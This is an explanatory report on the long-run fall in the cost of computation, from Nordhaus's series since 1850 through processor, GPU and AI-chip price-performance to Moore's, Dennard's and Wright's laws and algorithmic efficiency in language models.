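| 1940s | 1,670 | 26 | 3.2 hours |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 0.764 | 4.3 minutes |
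| 1960s | 2.9 million | 0.034 | 10 seconds |
| 1970s | 75 million | 0.00059 | 0.14 seconds |
| 1980s | 150 million | 0.000047 | 0.012 seconds |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 0.00000002 | 5 millionths of a second |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.00000000014 | 30 billionths of a second |

Two entries here differ from Nordhaus's printed table, which has misprints. It gives the 1950s cost as $76.40, but the growth rates he calculated from the same data match a cost of $0.764. Judging by the same growth rates, the printed working time for the 1980s is ten times too high.

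By 2006, the best value on the market was about $0.00000000006 per million calculations, which gives the seven trillion-fold fall since 1850.

Very little of the fall in price happened before the Second World War. In 1909, the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a test in which a clerk paid eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand. With a Burroughs machine, the same clerk took a minute and a half. The test may overstate this sixfold gain, because Burroughs was selling the machines and had no reason to choose a fast clerk.

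A contest in Tokyo in 1946 makes the pre-war progress look even smaller. The US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan competed against an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. In the addition round, each had to add 50 numbers of three to six digits, which Nordhaus estimates was about as much adding as in the Burroughs test. The abacus champion averaged 75 seconds and the calculator operator 120. They drew at multiplication and division, and the abacus champion won four of the five contests. An expert with an electric machine thus took longer to add in 1946 than an ordinary clerk had supposedly taken with a Burroughs in 1909, so either Burroughs had exaggerated or adding machines had barely improved in 37 years.

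Most abacus users were much slower than the champion. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but the lowest Japanese abacus licence required working only about 10% faster than by hand.

In a statistical test for a change in trend, 1944 is the most likely year, though the data don't rule out the years on either side. Before 1945, the price fell by an estimated 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The medians in the table imply a faster fall, about fivefold between hand calculation and the machines of 1900–1939, but with so few early machines, either figure could be right.

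The first electronic computers were much faster than anything before them but not much cheaper to use. The median speed rose 94-fold between 1900–1939 and the 1940s, though the cost per calculation fell less than fourfold. Large price falls began in the 1950s, when the median cost dropped 34-fold in a decade.

After the war the price kept falling, but the pace varied. It fell by 36% a year from 1945 to 1955, 35% from 1955 to 1965, 30% from 1965 to 1975, 19% from 1975 to 1985, 52% from 1985 to 1995 and 46% after that (converted from Nordhaus's logarithmic rates). Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown in the middle of this period. Moore's law can't be the whole explanation for the fall, because the price had already been falling rapidly for 20 years when Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing.

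The fastest machines were not the cheapest per calculation. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell desktop computer in 2004.

### How far to trust the trillions

Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Published estimates of an early machine's performance differ by up to a factor of three. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the pre-war trend, where the whole gain may be only tenfold, but very little for the much larger gain since 1850.

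The changing mix of tasks is a deeper problem. A clerk added numbers, while a computer in 2006 might simulate the weather. If we count only additions, the result hardly changes, since Nordhaus's index and the speed of addition grew at close to the same rate between 1900 and 1978. If we count the tasks of 2006, the price must have fallen faster than he reports, because nobody in 1850 could have done most of them at any price. Nordhaus concludes that his figures probably understate the fall.

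Modern benchmarks don't agree with each other either. Nordhaus and his colleague Eric Weese compared two popular tests on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. One showed performance per dollar improving at a logarithmic rate of 38% a year and the other at 24%, and the tests' publishers couldn't explain the difference. Over the ten years to 2002, the slower-moving of these two tests improved at 52% a year and Nordhaus's own index at 62%, a gap that compounds to a factor of 2.7 over the decade.

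The index also leaves out software. This hardly matters for an adding machine, which needed little more than a roll of paper, but it is a serious omission for a modern computer. The direction of the error isn't obvious, because buyers pay for software on top of the hardware, but better software also gets more done with each operation.

Official statistics show much smaller falls. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell at a logarithmic rate of 18.7% a year between 1969 and 2004, after adjusting for general inflation, while Nordhaus's price of computing fell at 50.7% over almost the same period. Over 35 years, prices would fall about 700-fold at the first rate and about 50 million-fold at the second.

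Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. First, government statisticians adjusted prices for a computer's components and features, such as the size of its memory, but didn't use a direct measure of its speed. Second, much of the price of a computer pays for things other than computing. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer built around it cost $809, with the rest paying for things like the disk drive, the case and pre-loaded software, which get cheaper more slowly. An index of the whole machine is right for measuring what a household gets for its money, but Nordhaus's index is better for tracking the price of a calculation.

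Other researchers have found similar long-run trends. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared an earlier version of Nordhaus's series with three others. Since the 1940s, the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every five years in both Nordhaus's data and a series by Muehlhauser and Rieber, and every 5.6 years in one by Sandberg and Bostrom. These series share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Nordhaus's series and Muehlhauser and Rieber's both draw on data that Moravec collected, and Sandberg and Bostrom used a dataset by John McCallum that Nordhaus also relied on in his 2007 study.

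Estimates of how quickly computing gets cheaper depend more on which operation is measured than on who measures it. Sandberg and Bostrom also measured FLOPs, the arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions that matters most for science and AI, and found that the amount a dollar buys grew tenfold only every 7.7 years. Over 60 years, a tenfold gain every five years makes computing a trillion times cheaper, while one every 7.7 years makes it about 60 million times cheaper.

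### Ordinary processors since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the series to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain weak productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s.

They took SPEC scores for central processors, the general-purpose chips that run most computers, and linked three generations of the tests using machines that appear in more than one. They then matched each chip to its price around its release, taken partly from archived price-comparison websites, and adjusted for inflation. Nordhaus priced whole computers, so the two series don't join exactly.

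SPEC reports separate scores for whole-number arithmetic and for numbers with decimal fractions. It also distinguishes speed, the time to finish one task, from rate, the number of tasks finished in a given time. That distinction became important after about 2005, when manufacturers began to improve chips mainly by adding processors, called cores, to each one. Extra cores increase the rate but often do little to improve speed.

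Coyle and Hampton report their results in base-10 logarithms, which makes the falls look smaller than they are. Their average of 19.5% a year for 2000–2005 is equivalent to a fall of 36% a year. The table converts their rates into ordinary yearly percentage falls.

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Whole numbers, one task | 22% | 13% | 5% |
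| Decimal fractions, many tasks | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Decimal fractions, one task | 30% | 17% | 15% rise |
| Average of the four | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Official US chip price index | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The last figure in the average row depends heavily on one of the four measures, which shows prices rising after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest this rise may reflect demand from AI and pandemic chip shortages. Without that measure, the average fall for 2015–2022 is about 9% a year instead of 3%. The SPEC results also come mostly from high-end servers and may not represent the computers that most people buy.

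Coyle and Hampton write in their abstract that the decline slowed from the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their own estimates don't support "not earlier", because the average yearly fall shrank by almost half after 2005, and the change was statistically significant on three of the four measures. In the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), they moved the date of the slowdown to 2010. It seems safer to say that the price of ordinary processors began to fall more slowly around 2005, and more slowly still around 2015.

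By then, much of the heavy computing was moving to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple operations at once. Manufacturers designed them to draw images for video games, but they also suit the arithmetic of AI. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of GPU computation fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% a year from 2015 to 2022.

How much this changes the overall picture depends on the share of the world's computing that runs on GPUs. Nobody had measured that share, so Coyle and Hampton tried different assumptions. If GPUs had reached only 5% of use by 2022, the combined price fell by 4% a year after 2015, only slightly faster than for ordinary processors alone. If they had reached 50%, it fell by 17% a year, almost as fast as in the decade before, which leaves 2005 as the only clear break in the trend.

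### AI chips

Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of the models Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar here is a chip's maximum theoretical speed divided by its launch price, without adjusting for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision in graphics, and by 41% a year for the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers often use. The price of a given amount of computation therefore fell by 24% and 29% a year respectively.

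The 32-bit figure is better than Coyle and Hampton's for the years after 2015, partly because the two studies count different things. In 2017 Nvidia began to add tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add tables of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues count these circuits' operations and argue that studies which treat them separately understate progress. Counting them is reasonable for AI, whose computation consists mostly of such multiplications, but programs that can't use tensor cores have gained much less.

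Scientific work that needs 64-bit precision has gained least. On GPUs with few 64-bit circuits, its performance per dollar grew by only 5% a year. The speed per dollar at which a chip can move data in and out of its main memory also grew by only 8% a year, so the headline rates overstate the gains for programs that spend most of their time waiting for data.

Epoch AI added up the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers spent on them, because launch prices don't show which chips people bought. Its data cover 24 chip models from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. To compare chips that work at different precisions, Epoch multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

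From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, whose price hardly changed. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, which accounted for almost 80% of spending by the end of 2025. With the switch nearly complete, performance per dollar was only 2 to 3% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter.

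A trend fitted to a single such jump depends heavily on where it starts and stops. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain, or about 40% a year, but a longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI's previous estimate, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), was lower and predates most of the Blackwell purchases.

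Sellers' margins also affect these figures. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit, while Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google designs the chip for its own use. An outside buyer of the TPU would probably have got less performance per dollar than the comparison suggests.

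Epoch AI still estimated the rate at 49% a year when it updated *Trends in AI* (2026) on 5 November 2026. But peak operations may no longer be the best measure of what a buyer gets. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for Epoch AI that the amount of agent work the world's stock of AI chips could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the stock's peak speed in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Agents keep rereading long conversations, so memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic.

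According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 for such work, a much larger advantage than it has in peak speed. Blackwell chips may therefore have cut the hardware cost of running agents by more than the price-performance series shows. But when Epoch AI checked the calculation using the AI model Kimi K3, a GB300 handled only about half the predicted load. Epoch AI expects a much smaller gain, about 2.2-fold, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200.

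## Why computing hardware gets cheaper

Each generation of AI chips does more work per dollar than the one before, as ordinary processors did for decades. The usual explanation is that transistors shrink. Economists have also pointed to manufacturers learning from production, higher research spending, and a growing market that funds both. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions about when prices should fall quickly, slowly or not at all.

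### Moore's law began as a claim about cost

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the source of Moore's law, is mainly about the cost of each component, although most people know the law as a rule about how many transistors fit on a chip. An integrated circuit puts many components, mostly electrical switches called transistors, on one piece of silicon. A simple circuit costs about the same to make and package however many components it has, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But each added component is another chance of a defect, and past some point so few circuits work that the cost per component rises.

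Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a circuit costs $10 to make regardless of how many components it has. With 10 components and 90% of circuits working, each usable component costs $1.11. With 50 components and 80% working, each costs 25 cents. With 200 components and only 10% working, each costs 50 cents, so the 50-component circuit is the cheapest per component. If the manufacturer then learns to get 60% of the 200-component circuits working, their usable components cost about 8 cents each, and 200 becomes the cheapest size.

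In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Three years earlier that number had been about ten, as he recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995). He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through just five points, from 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 65,000 components in 1975, a doubling every year. The version of his prediction now in common use has the number doubling every two years.

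Fitting more transistors on a chip doesn't always make each one cheaper. If a new process fits 20% more transistors on a silicon wafer that costs 50% more to make, each transistor costs 25% more (1.5/1.2), assuming the same share of chips work. Moore's law in its popular form could therefore continue for a while after transistors stopped getting cheaper.

### What happens when a transistor shrinks

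Shrinking a transistor also makes it faster and reduces the energy it uses. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) calculated by how much in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. In the type of transistor they studied, a voltage on a gate lets current flow through a channel in the silicon below, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. They divided the voltage and every dimension, including the insulator's thickness, by the same factor, κ. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, therefore stayed the same, and the smaller device behaved like the larger one.

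The rest follows step by step:

- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of the area, so κ² times as many fit on a chip.
- Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls to 1/κ.
- The switching time is capacitance × voltage / current. All three fall to 1/κ, so the switching time does too.
- The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage², so it falls to 1/κ³.
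- The power per unit of area is the number of transistors × switches per second × energy per switch, or κ² × κ × 1/κ³, which is 1.

| Quantity | Change | For κ = 1.4 | For κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 2 | 25 |
| Switching time | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row mattered most because it meant engineers could put more and faster transistors on a chip without better cooling. Dennard and colleagues checked the theory by building two sets of transistors, with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick (κ = 5). When they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets gave very similar measurements.

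The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical scaling factor κ for one generation of chips, with the cost of a chip staying about the same. A chip with about twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, can do up to 2.7 times as many calculations in the same time. If a generation takes two years, the price of a calculation should fall by about 40% a year.

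After 1985, the cost of computation in Nordhaus's series fell faster than that, by roughly half each year. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, suggests this was likely because designers doubled clock speeds in each generation, mostly by splitting the work into shorter steps and improving circuits. Twice as many transistors running at twice the speed could do four times the work, which over a two-year generation would cut the cost of computation by 50% a year. The close match with Nordhaus's series is partly luck, since extra transistors rarely produce a proportional gain in performance. The higher clock speeds also used more power, and power per unit of chip area rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s.

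### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues had already identified the problem in 1974, which is that a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, falls. The steepness of that relationship depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, changing the threshold by about 160 millivolts changes the leakage by a factor of a hundred. With hundreds of millions of transistors on a chip, lowering the threshold soon makes leakage a large part of the chip's power consumption. But if engineers keep the threshold fixed and lower only the supply voltage, the transistors slow down.

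Supply voltages therefore stopped falling at around 1 volt, below which leakage becomes a serious problem, according to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge. The insulator was another obstacle because it leaks significantly once it is less than seven atoms thick, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes. New insulating materials such as hafnium oxide eased that problem from 2007, but they did not ease the limit on voltage.

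Authors date the end of Dennard scaling differently because they look at different symptoms. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltage scaling slow in the 130-nanometre generation, and one generation earlier in the fastest processors. Coyle and Hampton put the end around 2004, while The Shape of Code uses 2007, when clock speeds stopped rising.

Transistors kept shrinking, so designers looked for ways to use more of them without running each one faster. One way was to divide the work among several processors. A circuit that runs at half speed can use a lower voltage, and energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage. If two circuits at 0.9 volts can do the work of one at 1.2 volts, they use 44% less energy but need twice the silicon. Dividing the work helps only when a program has enough work that can run at the same time.

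Specialised chips save energy in another way. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data around, and a circuit built for one kind of calculation can skip most of that. Designers of AI chips also reduced the precision of the arithmetic. Long multiplication of two 16-digit numbers takes 256 single-digit products, while two 8-digit numbers take 64, so halving the digits cuts the work to about a quarter. The same is true of binary digits, and shorter numbers also take less memory. These savings are large, but most of them can't be repeated for long, since a developer who has gone from 32 binary digits to 4 can halve the number only twice more.

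If the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years but their speed stays the same, the price of a calculation should fall by at most 29% a year. Coyle and Hampton's prices for 2005–2015 fell more slowly, by 21 to 22% a year for running many tasks at once and 13 to 17% for running a single task.

### Learning by producing

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed a different explanation in 1936. He found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. Wright's law is:

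cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, multiplies the cost per unit by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th about $11. The cost depends on cumulative production rather than time, so it falls by the same amount whether those ten doublings take five years or fifty. A factory with constant output takes longer to complete each doubling than the last, so its costs fall more slowly over time.

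The obvious thing for chipmakers to learn is how to make fewer defective chips. Moore thought this needed only engineering effort, not new fundamental research. But Wright's original result was for a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, and chipmakers replace their designs every few years, so experience with one design may not carry over to the next. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) cites a study of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, in which experience carried over for only two of seven generations, although it spread readily between firms and countries.

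In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the broadest comparison of Wright's law with rival formulas, covering 62 technologies from transistors to beer. They repeatedly picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to then and measured the error in its forecasts of later costs. They generalised Moore's law to mean that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual output, which represents economies of scale, did slightly worse over short periods.

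The small lead for Wright's law is weak evidence that production drives costs down. Wright's law predicts the cost at a given level of production, so a forecaster would also have to predict production, which adds another source of error. Forecast errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

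### Why the two laws look alike

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained the resemblance decades earlier. Suppose cost falls at a logarithmic rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g:

cost = A × e^(−mt) and N = B × e^(gt)

Eliminating time t gives a cost proportional to N^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with b = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for nearly all the technologies they studied, and that the values of b they measured were close to m/g.

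For example, suppose cost falls at a continuous annual rate of 0.35 while production grows at 0.70. One analyst concludes that cost falls by 30% a year, and another that it falls by 29% per doubling of production. Both conclusions fit the past perfectly, and their forecasts differ only if production growth changes. If growth drops to 0.35, the first analyst still expects cost to fall by 30% a year, while the second expects 16%. Even then, a change in growth does little to show which analyst is right if people bought more because products got cheaper.

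Lafond and colleagues avoided both problems by studying US military production in the Second World War, when the needs of the battlefield largely determined how much equipment was made, whatever it cost. Output rose steeply and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Across 152 series on labour productivity, cost data for more than 500 products and indices of contract prices, about half the fall in cost was associated with experience and half with the passage of time. The effect of experience varied widely between products.

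This is the best evidence that production itself lowers costs, but it comes from tanks, ships and aircraft, and it doesn't show what changed in the factories. Ilzetzki found that extra wartime demand for aircraft raised productivity mostly in plants that were short of capacity. Managers there improved production methods, outsourced work and fought absenteeism. That looks more like a response to pressure than like the steady build-up of skill that Wright's law suggests.

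Recent AI chips don't fit a simple learning curve in the short run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Learning should have cut costs fastest during the 2023 surge, but most of the gain in performance per dollar came later, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. However, performance per dollar reflects prices rather than production costs, and the surge in demand may have let Nvidia keep any savings as profit.

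### How steady the trend is

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, left production out and asked how far anyone could trust a time trend. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. Forecast errors then have two sources, the accumulated shocks and any mistake in estimating the drift. For independent shocks, the expected squared error grows in proportion to:

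τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce, because a year of faster-than-usual progress tends to be followed by another.

Transistor prices fell by 39% a year (a drift of −0.50) and DRAM prices by 36% (−0.45), while solar panel prices fell by about 10% and those of most chemicals by less. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. For DRAM, the method's central forecast is a 90-fold fall in price over ten years, and its full formulas give about a two-thirds chance of a fall between 15-fold and 560-fold. The study dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement, so its results can show how reliably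 an improving technology keeps improving but can't be used to predict whether a new one will start to improve.

### The growing research bill

The steady growth in transistor counts hides a steep rise in the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, added up the research spending of more than two dozen chipmakers and equipment suppliers. They divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers, then defined:

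research productivity = growth rate of transistor counts / effective number of researchers

Transistor counts grew steadily by about 35% a year in log terms from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. On Bloom and colleagues' most conservative measure of spending, it fell eightfold. Some of the extra researchers may have duplicated each other's work, but even if that halved the growth rate of useful effort, useful effort still rose about fourfold.

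Counts doubled about 21 or 22 times over those years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If research effort stopped growing and that pattern continued, progress would slow gradually rather than stop. A doubling that takes two years would be followed by one that takes 2.3 years, then 2.6, and after about 13 years a doubling would take nearly four. To keep the old pace, research has to grow by about 7% a year, and no industry can keep growing faster than the whole economy forever.

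This account explains how miniaturisation happened, because research made smaller transistors possible. It also offers another reading of Wright's law. A firm that sells more can afford more research, so cumulative production may partly be a proxy for research spending.

### Demand and the industry roadmap

Chips have large fixed costs for research, design and factories, but each extra chip costs little to make. A bigger market spreads the fixed costs over more chips, as a longer print run did for books. Moore made the same point in 1965 when he suggested spreading engineering costs over several identical items.

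Chipmakers also have a coordination problem. Each new generation of chips needs printing equipment, materials and design software from different companies, and none of these is much use without the others. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each coming generation would require and when. Bloom and colleagues note that people in the industry often treat the doubling as a target for research. A shared target may explain why progress was so regular, because a company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep up. But Moore saw a steady doubling before any roadmap existed, and even with a target the industry still needed the 18-fold rise in research. The size of the effect is unknown because there is no identical chip industry without a roadmap to compare.

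In the short run, demand can push prices up. DRAM makers have moved capacity towards servers and the stacked memory that sits next to AI chips. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and would rise another 55 to 60% in the next. Together, these increases would more than double prices in six months. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%.

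Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold, enough to undo more than three years of falling prices at the long-run rate in Farmer and Lafond's data. The rise is also about five standard deviations from the trend. Their model assumes that yearly shocks follow a bell curve, in which case a rise this large should practically never happen. Part of the rise probably reflects a shift to more expensive kinds of memory, but the model still seems to understate the risk of a large shock.

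Manufacturing costs can hardly have risen as much, so most of the increase is probably higher profit margin. Prices were still rising late in the year, though more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading makers to cut supply by 30 to 50% over the following two to three quarters.

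Rising memory prices have a large effect on the cost of AI hardware. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when their total capital spending will rise by 50%. On those figures, their other capital spending would fall by about 9% that year. A price index for AI processors alone would not capture the effect of memory prices.

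High margins give manufacturers a reason to build factories, so the rise in prices may well reverse. Solar panels also became more expensive for a few years in the 2000s, when material costs rose, before their long price decline resumed.

### The breaks of the 1940s and 2000s

Miniaturised chips came too late to explain the break around 1944, since engineers began to work on integrated circuits only in the late 1950s.

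Learning by producing doesn't explain it either. The total number of mechanical calculators ever made grew more than 5,000-fold between 1860 and 1920, or over 12 doublings. If costs fell by 20% per doubling, they should have dropped 16-fold, but in Nordhaus's data the median cost of a calculation fell only 1.6-fold between the late 19th century and 1900–1939. The machines may have become much cheaper to make, but a clerk still had to operate them. At the median speed of 1900–1939, a million calculations took about 15 hours of a clerk's time, which accounted for roughly half their total cost. The first electronic computers, by contrast, were mostly built one at a time, so their makers had little production experience.

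In the 1940s, electronic computers began to replace machines with moving parts. Their switches were electronic, and they could carry out a long series of operations without a person entering each number. Wartime demand helped pay for this change. The US Army, for example, funded ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables. Moore's law and Wright's law describe how a technology improves once it exists, and neither has a term for replacing one technology with another.

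Growth in transistor counts can't explain why the price of computing hardware fell so slowly from 1975 to 1985, because the counts grew at much the same rate in the following decade, when the price fell far faster.

The slowdown after 2005 fits the end of Dennard scaling well, in both its timing and its pattern. If heat was the obstacle, single-task speed should have suffered first, while chips with more processors kept getting faster at running many tasks at once. Coyle and Hampton found that single-task performance began to improve more slowly around 2005, but performance on many simultaneous tasks kept improving at its earlier pace until about 2015. A general shortage of new ideas or slower growth in production would not explain why the two slowed at different times.

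But the price of running many tasks also fell only about half as fast after 2005, even though performance kept improving at the same rate. Chips must have stopped getting cheaper or become more expensive. Dennard scaling doesn't explain that, but higher manufacturing costs or weaker competition could. The price data can't separate these two explanations.

The further slowdown around 2015 has no single obvious cause. Rising research costs could explain such a gradual slowdown, but so could a shift of money and talent to other chips. Computation on GPUs was still getting cheaper much faster, probably because graphics and AI divide easily into thousands of operations that can run at the same time.

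## How better algorithms cut the computation a task needs

Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, whereas better chips make each operation cheaper. Better algorithms also work on machines people already own. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million by reading from the top takes half a million checks on average. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name and repeating takes at most 20. On a list of ten names, the same method saves only a few checks. How much a better algorithm saves therefore depends on the size of the problem, and this matters a great deal for AI.

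Algorithms were improving quickly long before language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the older evidence. Successive versions of one program for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Another team ran 2019 software for logic puzzles on 1999 hardware, and early-2000s software on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about as many problems, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better chips. Progress was very uneven, though. In a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, 30 to 43% improved faster than hardware on problems of size one million, while many others stagnated.

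### Training a model and running it

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter in use and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter:

operations to train ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

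operations per answer ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens processed

An improvement can reduce one of these without reducing the other, and some techniques reduce the second by increasing the first.

### How training became more efficient

Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones, a step called attention. It loses less information over long passages than an LSTM does, and during training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Developers also found better procedures for adjusting the parameters, removed duplicates and low-quality text from the training data, and learned how to divide a given amount of training computation between more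 parameters and more text.

Ho and colleagues estimated the combined effect from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each, they had a score for how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They fitted a formula for the prediction error L:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are the "effective" numbers of parameters and training tokens. Each is the true number multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more tokens. In the best fit, the operations needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

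Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000-fold when extrapolated over 2014 to 2023. They doubted this figure because nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also found that better algorithms accounted for 5 to 40% of the improvement in performance. The rest came from using more computation, which grew about a million-fold over the same years.

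### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations that could explain a gain of thousands of times in algorithmic efficiency. They removed one innovation at a time from a small transformer and counted how many more operations it then needed to reach the same error. Every innovation they tested reduced the operations needed by less than a factor of four, and most by far less. A modern transformer with all of them needed 6.3 times fewer operations than an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains together gives a higher figure, 16.7, probably because developers tune the parts of a model to work with each other, so removing one reduces efficiency more than adding it had raised it. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold.

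They found most of the missing gain by training larger models. Above a floor that no model can beat, error falls as a power of the number of training operations, C. Write it as a₁ × C^(−α₁) for the LSTM and a₂ × C^(−α₂) for the transformer. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times more operations the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C:

gain = constant × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, but if the transformer's exponent is 20% larger, the gain grows about fourfold with each thousandfold increase in C. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at an easy error target to 26-fold at a harder one. The other innovations tested at different scales, including all those added to transformers since 2017, showed little sign of a gain that grows with scale.

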